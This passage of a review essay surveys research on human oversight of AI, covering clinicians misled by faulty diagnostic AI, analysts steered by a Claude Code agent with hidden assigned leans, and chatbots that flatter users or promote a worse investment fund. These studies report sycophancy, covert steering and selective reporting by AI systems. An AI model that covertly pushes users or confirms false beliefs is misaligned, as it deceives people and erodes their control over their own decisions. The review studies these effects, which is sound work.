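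Case difficulty and the doctor's seniority may explain some of the disagreement. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Each worked under two conditions, seeing the AI's answer either alongside the video or after giving their own diagnosis. Diagnosing first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could make the physicians less accurate in difficult ones, which the study attributes to experts resisting advice that contradicts a judgement they have already made. Seeing the AI's answer at once reduced this resistance but risked automation bias in simpler cases.

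These results are consistent with each other if judging first mainly helps doctors notice when they disagree with the AI. Confident specialists such as the radiologists may then keep their answer even when the AI is right, while doctors who have less experience, or who have seen a high official accuracy figure for the AI, may abandon theirs even when the AI is wrong. No trial has yet tested this explanation by varying the doctors' confidence and the AI's stated accuracy together.

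With a language model, the order can also affect the AI's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US clinicians working with a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. When clinicians went first, they pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard the clinician's answers. A second opinion that repeats the first is unlikely to expose its errors, so a system meant to check a doctor should receive the case without the doctor's diagnosis.

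Overall scores in the two groups did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. The researchers had not planted errors and the AI was usually right, so this advantage may not hold when the AI is failing.

### Wrong advice from a language model

The heart-sound system gave a one-word answer, but a language model also explains its answer, which could help a doctor find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could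 consult conventional sources as well as recommendations from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Half received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which version of the advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. These figures include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the difference in scores on those cases was about 28 points.

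Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians who didn't consult it presumably diluted the effect. But the trial had no group without AI, so its result combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. A physician who ignored every flawed recommendation might still score lower than one who received correct ones. The paper attributes the whole difference to automation bias, which the trial's design cannot establish. The heart-sound trial supports that interpretation better, because it also measured unaided diagnoses and found that doctors did worse with the failing AI than without it.

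The mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS describes has a similar weakness, though its effect was much larger. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten suggestions from the supposed AI were correct, to make it credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

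Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI that explained its reasoning about skin conditions. Wrong explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians did not show the same pattern.

Warning doctors about particular answers may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI and six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the AI's recommendations. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.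 The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians were relying on other AI systems to help them check the first. If all four models made the same mistake, a wrong answer could get a green light.

### What happens to the skill of checking

The doctors in the heart-sound trial could still classify the recordings unaided, although many failed to act on what they knew. A doctor who has lost the skill has no independent judgement to compare with the AI's. Researchers have started to look for this loss of skill in colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

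The usual measure of a colonoscopist's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

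The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience, so a lack of training cannot explain the result.

However, the study did not randomise when the centres introduced AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. One large change was the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have worked under more pressure. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting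 for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the colonoscope.

Chance may also have exaggerated the decline. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls. Detection rates that are unusually high for three months tend to be closer to average in the next three, with or without AI, a pattern called *regression to the mean*. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

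Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was not significantly different from the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. They suggest that such trials may have overstated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. Another possibility is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The Polish data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

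Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able. In reply to a different objection, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much within a few months, which also counts against a rapid loss of ability. They suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using AI. Doctors could start searching carefully again tomorrow, but they would need retraining if they could no longer recognise a flat adenoma. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it.

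### How far the trials resemble practice

Of the 48 participants in the heart-sound trial, 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, who work under supervision. Taking professional experience into account did not change the trial's conclusions, so the large share of trainees is less of a concern.

The artificial setting is a more serious limit. Participants heard a recording and knew only the patient's sex, age group and where on the chest the sound came from. In a clinic they could ask about symptoms, examine the patient or order an ultrasound scan, and any of these might reveal that the AI was wrong. But they would also face fatigue, interruptions and time pressure. The six written cases in Pakistan had much the same drawback, since physicians didn't have to gather the information from a patient themselves.

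Real systems rarely fail as fast as the heart-sound AI, which went from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings. A more typical fault might affect only one group of patients, or come and go. Doctors would probably find such a fault harder to notice than a complete collapse with mismatched sound and pictures, so the 37.5% who reported a decline when asked may overstate how many would notice a typical fault. Everyone also received the blocks in the same order, and the mismatch appeared only in the last block. Schlicker and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the final result came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatch.

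Seeded-error trials also contain far more errors than a usable medical system would make. They measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but their average scores do not predict how patients would fare with an AI that is wrong once in 50 cases.

### When doctor and AI together beat the doctor alone

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A doctor working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. In their study, doctors working with the AI failed the first standard in the first block and the second standard in the last block, but other studies have found clear benefits from combining doctors and AI.

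In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82% after seeing it. AI reduced the number of very poor scores in particular. Among clinicians who judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some also checked the AI's claims. One pointed out that the AI had described a patient as feverish when the recorded temperature was below the fever threshold.

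However, the clinicians did not score higher than the AI alone. They met the second standard but not the first, and most of their improvement could have come from adopting good advice. The heart-sound trial shows that following an AI's advice can also make doctors do worse than they would unaided when the advice is bad.

Doctors can also lose accuracy by trusting an AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave it too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, proposes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure.

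This division of work would avoid the losses that occur when doctors overrule a better system. But no doctor would read the cases the AI handles confidently, so doctors could fail to notice a system that was confident but failing, and someone else would have to watch for that. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to do this than doctors treating patients under time pressure, because hospitals and developers can track a system's results across many patients and see when the share of positive diagnoses shifts.

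## Analysts whose AI agent was assigned its opinions by coin flip

Researchers can count the mistakes doctors make when they follow a failing AI, but they can't do that for much expert work, because more than one answer is defensible. For example, an economist evaluating a job-training scheme must choose whether to measure wages or employment, and neither choice is wrong. An AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, can now do most of the work in such an evaluation. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

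Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this assumption in a randomised trial. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports the results for 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another.

### Four analytical choices and a recommendation

The participants acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either rolling it out to all farms or discontinuing it. The board had set a threshold of about a 3–4% productivity gain, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*AI悄悄“带偏”专家*, 2026). Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

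The task had four analytical choices and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's list of them.

| Decision | Options | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | Whether extra spending counts against the service |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | Whether to compare how productive farms are, or how much they changed |
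| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms | Whether the estimate describes all members or only those who joined |
| Weighting | By production, or per farm | Whether large farms count for more |
| Recommendation | Discontinue, or roll out | What the cooperative does |

The choice of comparison method shows why both options can be defensible. Farms joined the service voluntarily, so those that joined may already have been better run. Levels adjustment compares them with other farms after allowing for recorded differences, such as size, but it assumes that unrecorded differences don't matter. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group improved. This removes any constant difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the service. Analysts cannot fully check either assumption with the data.

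For each decision a participant made, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received this lean in hidden instructions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, says the instructions also required the agent to argue honestly, leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Nobody told the participants about the leans, and none of them guessed.

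### What the coin flip measures

Analysts might often agree with an ordinary agent simply because both learned the same methods from the same textbooks. The Dane County judge likewise agreed with most of the bail formula's recommendations without seeing them.

Assigning each agent's opinion by coin flip solves this problem. Suppose 90% of analysts would choose difference-in-differences on their own. If they all ignored their agents, 90% of those whose agent favours difference-in-differences would still agree with it, as would 10% of those whose agent favours levels adjustment. Each group is half of the analysts, so average agreement would be 50%, and it would be 50% whatever the analysts preferred. Agreement well above 50% is therefore evidence of influence, and researchers don't need to know which option is better.

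On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Suppose they follow the agent equally often whichever of two options, A or B, it favours. Then 86% choose A when the agent favours A, and 14% choose A when it favours B. The flip rate is the difference, 72 percentage points, which is also the effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report (p < 0.001). The flip rate would still be 72 points if 96% followed the agent towards A and 76% followed it towards B, because the shares choosing A would be 96% and 24%.

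The 72 points are a better measure of the agent's influence than the 86%, because some people who agreed with the agent would have made the same choice anyway. Suppose that, of 100 decisions, 72 follow the agent's opinion and 28 would be the same whatever its opinion was. The agent's assigned opinion will match about half of those 28 by chance, giving 72 + 14 = 86. This assumes nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it. If some people did, the agent moved more than 72 of the 100 decisions toward its opinion, but at most 86.

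### From the choices to the recommendation

The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.069). Each person made only one recommendation, so the trial had much less data on this question than on the analytical choices.

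By that stage, participants had an estimate and could compare it with the board's threshold, which may have made them harder to persuade. But the estimate depended on the earlier choices. Suppose the advisers persuade farms to spend 5% more on fertiliser and other inputs, and these farms then harvest 6% more per hectare. That increase is well above the threshold, but yield per operating cost has risen by only about 1%. An analyst could therefore apply the board's rule independently and still reach a recommendation that followed from the agent's choice of outcome measure.

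Herdağdelen and colleagues examined this indirect route in an exploratory analysis, meaning one they had not committed to in advance. The leans on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is a rough figure because there were only 50 participants and four leans with two options each make 16 combinations, or about three participants per combination. It still suggests that the coin flips had a large influence on what the analysts recommended to the cooperative.

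The trial also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as ending a service whose estimated benefit exceeded the threshold. The estimated effect was 23 points, but the p-value was 0.110, so there may have been no effect.

### Following before forming a view

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. According to KIberblick, the researchers suspect that many participants had no opinion at that point. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so someone who didn't ask could easily miss that there was a choice to make.

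People give up more when they abandon a view they already hold than when they accept a suggestion without having a view. Participants who had taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed (implying a rate of about 7%). A coin flip had chosen the agent's side, so there is no reason to think the switches led to better choices on average. Still, some of the original views may have been tentative, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a good argument.

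IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, but fifty people are too few to rule out moderate differences between such groups. The participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject. A statistician new to agriculture has little basis for disputing an agent's argument for yield per hectare, while someone who had spent years advising farms might have had firm reasons to prefer yield per operating cost.

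Expertise did seem to matter in a study where work could be plainly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, though they completed less as a result. Such scrutiny can catch a bug in code, but it will find no fault in a defensible choice of outcome measure. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for errors will miss an agent's influence on such choices.

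### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not simply lost track of what was in the analysis. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Neither figure proves that people were unaware of the agent's influence. There are a limited number of reasons to prefer difference-in-differences, so an analyst who had chosen it without the agent would probably give some of the same ones, although the near-verbatim repetitions are harder to explain this way. Analysts justifying a method also normally give reasons for it without saying who suggested it, so leaving out the agent is not necessarily concealment. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

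A manager who read these justifications would still learn very little about where the choices came from, because the reasons are sound, the analysts remember their decisions, and hardly any of them mention the agent. The analysts' confidence wouldn't help either, since those who followed every one of the agent's leans were as sure of their recommendation as the others. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

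About half of the participants (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been right, since the agent's lean on the recommendation itself had only a modest and uncertain effect. They may have weighed the estimate against the threshold themselves, but they may also have underestimated how much the agent had contributed to the estimate.

### Fewer serious errors with the agent

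The agent also appears to have improved the work. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% contained serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. An employer could reasonably prefer analysts who defer to the agent on four defensible choices over analysts who make serious errors more than half the time.

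The trial doesn't establish that the agent caused the whole difference. All 50 participants had an agent, so the analyses without AI came from a separate comparison group. Coin flips determined which opinion each agent favoured, but people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. If the analysts without AI were less skilled or less motivated, that would account for part of the gap in errors. Chance is a less likely explanation, because a gap of 49 points would be surprising even with a small comparison group. Iqbal found that people who delegated more produced more invalid solutions, so the same benefit shouldn't be expected in every task.

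If the 55% is anywhere near right, human oversight may be weak, because analysts who often make serious errors on a task when they work alone may also struggle to recognise the rarer errors an agent makes on it.

### Does deferring cost anything here?

The hidden instructions made the agent argue harder for one option than an ordinary agent might. Without them, an agent might describe both options evenly or mention its preference only in passing, and analysts might follow it less. The 86% therefore measures how analysts respond to an agent that argues for one side, not how often they defer to Claude Code in daily work. An ordinary agent could have more influence in some cases, for example if it picks an outcome measure while writing the code and doesn't mention the choice.

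The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and a poor recommendation had no effect on a real farm, so participants may have thought less about their choices than they would for a client. Researchers would need to repeat the trial on other tasks, preferably with analysts who know the subject, to find out how much of the effect depends on this setting.

KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration stops researchers from seeing the results and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking answer. Late registration offers less protection, but it can't account for an effect this large. If all 50 people made all four choices and the first 17 followed the agent every time, the other 33 must have followed it in about 104 of 132 decisions, or 79%, which is still a flip rate of about 58 points.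 The late registration matters more for the uncertain results on the final recommendation.

The most basic objection is that deferring to the agent may do no harm when two options are equally defensible. Neither of the losses in Guo and colleagues' framework arises if both options are equally good. An analyst who accepts the agent's choice of weighting can spend the time saved checking the data. The trial also measured AI influence rather than a loss of effective control. Participants could have rejected any of the agent's suggestions, and most may have seen no reason to.

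This objection holds only if the choice of weighting doesn't affect anything the cooperative cares about. Weighting by production counts large farms more heavily, so a service that helps them and does little for small farms will look better than it would if every farm counted equally. Both weightings are statistically defensible, but choosing between them depends on whom the cooperative should serve. Its members might want to decide that themselves, and they can't if the analyst never noticed there was a choice.

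An analyst can find out whether the choices matter by running the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the analysis, which a coding agent can produce quickly. If all 16 estimates exceed the board's threshold, the threshold supports the same policy whatever the agent chose. If only eight do, the recommendation depends on the choices, and the analyst should tell the board about them. Turner similarly wants to be able to explain how an analysis's conclusions might change under the alternatives before signing it.

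Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Their trial tested neither idea, and the medical trials in which people judged first had mixed results.

### When many teams use the same model

In the trial, the assigned leans pointed in different directions, so their effects largely cancelled out across the 50 participants. An ordinary model's preferences would not cancel out if it favoured the same option for everyone. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned lean chose the same combination of five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Random picks would have produced any particular combination in about 3% of runs (1 in 32). If the five choices were independent, the agent must have made each one the same way about 98% of the time.

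If two teams analyse the cooperative's data separately, and each is equally likely to choose either option, they will agree on all four analytical choices about 6% of the time (1 in 16). If both teams use a model with the same preferences and follow it in 86% of decisions, they will agree on any one choice 76% of the time, because both follow the model with probability 0.86² and both depart from it with probability 0.14². They will then agree on all four choices about 33% of the time (0.76⁴). This assumes that people follow an ordinary agent as often as they followed the one in the trial, which nobody has shown.

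Agreement between separate teams normally counts as evidence because each team could have approached the problem differently. If 20 teams use the same model, about 17 of them might choose yield per hectare, and a reader could mistake one model's tendency for a professional consensus. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus and of a loss of independence in AI safety reviews. Teams that use the same model to assess a new system could end up with the same assumptions about which risks to measure, so several favourable reviews would provide less reassurance than they seem to.

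Other evidence suggests that agents don't always converge. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analyse the same data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already studied this question with these data. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more diverse. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human ones.

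The two findings are compatible, because an agent could explore many methods and still favour the same one whenever it has to choose. The farm task required a single choice at each step, whereas an agent that can report dozens of versions in one run has plenty of room for variety. The immigration study also showed signs of uniformity. Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95% of its runs, and both agents seem to have built a combined measure of support for social policy from a more uniform set of questions than the human teams did.

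The immigration study found a different weakness in how the agents interpreted their estimates. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs concluding in favour of it rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as a requirement that four of six estimates be negative and statistically significant for the hypothesis to count as supported. A reader who checked the numbers would find nothing wrong with them. The farming cooperative's board had set a threshold that served as this kind of rule, which may be one reason the agent's lean affected the recommendation less than it affected the analytical choices.

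### Recommendations that come with reasons

The agent in the farm trial always argued for its side, so we can't separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of naming an option. An experiment on screening proposals did vary whether an AI gave reasons.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), 228 people screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions, about 13 per person. The proposals were entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that supports social innovation. The participants were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025). One group screened without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

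Both AI groups received recommendations from GPT-4, so comparing them shows the effect of the written reasons. Screeners relied on the AI more when it gave reasons. Lane and Boussioux call this an oversight paradox, because organisations often add explanations to help people judge an AI's output for themselves. They attribute the effect to the heavy mental load of screening quickly, when people may accept a fluent rationale instead of making their own assessment.

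Greater reliance isn't necessarily worse, since a screener who has missed a flaw in a proposal benefits from having it pointed out. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that AI assistance brought reviewers' evaluations closer to those of experts, especially among novices. Determining whether the written reasons improved decisions would require knowing how often they led screeners to accept right recommendations and how often wrong ones.

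MIT Solve warns that persuasive AI rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. Experts can overlook such ideas too, so even closer agreement between reviewers and experts could hide the problem. Solve received more than 2,900 applications in 2025 and says that its AI tool halved screening time while maintaining quality. If one model writes the reasons for every application, many reviewers could reject the same kind of proposal because the model consistently undervalues it, and adding more reviewers who read the same reasons would do little to correct this.

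## People who act on a chatbot's advice

An analyst who defers to an AI agent usually has a client or manager who may question the result. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner, or where to invest their savings, has nobody in that role, so the person making the decision is also the only one who can notice that the advice is bad.

Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, to look for signs that its advice leads people astray (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*).

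### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude could distort their beliefs by misleading them about their suitability for other work, or distort their value judgements by leading them to put salary above the creative fulfilment they actually care about. Their actions would be distorted if they sent a cover letter drafted by Claude that left out what really motivates them. Neither following advice nor losing a skill counts as disempowerment in itself.

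A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to such distortions. One Claude model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as routine coding, and a more capable one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is mild if Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion. For actions, "severe" means the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

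| | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

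All these figures are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. In a test against human ratings, the model's rating was within one level of the human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

### Potential harm and observed harm

The last column of the table gives the number of conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The users who expressed regret noticed that something had gone wrong, but too late to have had effective control over the decision.

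Such signs appeared in roughly one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and one in 50 of those with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions. The other users didn't necessarily resist. Someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low. The figures could also be too high, because the events are so rare that if the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for the whole figure for actions.

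Claude seldom pushed people towards something they had not asked for. Users requested verdicts and ready-made messages, and usually accepted them with little objection. The risk of false beliefs came mostly from *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and rarely from invented facts. For instance, Claude agreed with some users who suspected that relatives or colleagues were spying on them. Such agreement is still AI influence if a challenge from Claude would have changed the person's mind.

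### Ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. The study's method partly explains this lower share, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. The share was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

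A person who believes something false has no reason to give a low rating to the chatbot that confirmed it, so ratings are a poor way to detect this harm. Similarly, in a study that Stanford (2026) describes, people who received overly agreeable advice about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right, and preferred the agreeable AI. Developers also use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

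The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but the cause is unclear. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took several months. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with a chatbot. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed, or better models may have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, making the remaining problems a larger share of the total. A shift towards riskier topics cannot explain all of the rise, because the share also rose within those topics.

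### What conversation logs cannot show

Suppose someone asks Claude to write a break-up message, sends it and regrets it the next day. We can't tell from the log whether they would have ended the relationship anyway, perhaps with a harsher message. Someone who believes their family is spying on them may have believed it for years before the conversation. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person over time.

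Measuring a chatbot's influence requires comparing the people it advises with similar people who receive different advice or none. Comparing chatbots with human advisers also helps, because friends and professionals sway people too, and that influence alone is not usually considered a loss of control over their lives.

### A choice between two funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) made all these comparisons in an online experiment with 2,300 investors. Each investor decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

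Someone who invests 100 units each time keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units per payment with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with B, before market growth. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so B is always better for this investor. For payments of 66 units or less, A is always better. Each investor therefore had one right answer, but the two kinds of fee made it hard to see.

The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had instructions to promote a randomly chosen provider. Investors did not know about these instructions. Some learned that the chatbot came from their bank, which might profit from their choice. Other investors chatted with a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the randomly assigned provider. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers.

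| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Flip rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% | 53 |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90% | 35% | 55 |
| Layperson | 80% | 49% | 31 |
| Financial professional | 82% | 38% | 44 |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. Human advice had a large effect, since laypeople who could earn a small bonus achieved more than half the chatbot's flip rate. The chatbot's advantage over laypeople is statistically clear. Its advantage over professionals is much less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. When the chatbot and the professionals promoted the worse fund, the difference between them could be due to chance.

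These figures also show roughly how well people told good advice from bad. Without advice, 36% would have chosen the worse fund. The neutrally presented chatbot reduced this to 13% when it promoted the better fund, so it corrected about 65% of the people who would have been wrong. When it promoted the worse fund, it misled about 46% of those who would have been right. Laypeople corrected about 45% and misled about 23%. These estimates assume that nobody chose a fund because the adviser opposed it. Bad advice from either source worked less well than good advice, but the chatbot misled twice as many people as laypeople did and corrected only about 1.4 times as many. If a chatbot were equally likely to promote either fund, investors would choose the better one 61% of the time, slightly less often than with no advice.

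Telling investors that the bank might profit made no significant difference. Their satisfaction gave them little warning that a chatbot was promoting the worse fund. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.1 when the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.8 when it promoted the worse one.

Greubel and colleagues also conclude that the chatbot can mislead people who choose well on their own. Among investors who put in at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse one. However, many of the 88% may have just picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which is the right choice for large investments. That rule gives the wrong answer for smaller investments, and only 28% of people who invested less than 67 units chose correctly without advice. People who rely on a rule of thumb may be easier to talk out of the right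 answer than people who have done the calculation.

Investors also had little reason to do the calculation, because at the index's average growth rate the wrong choice cost less than ten pence. People might check a chatbot's advice more carefully when their own pension is at stake, although real fees are often harder to compare.

### Whether AI sways people more than other people do

The fund experiment cannot separate the effect of what the chatbot wrote from the effect of investors knowing it was an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) offers evidence that the content matters. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that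 was limited to human writing speed and message length.

In both of these studies, the AI was trying to persuade people. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without any discussion.

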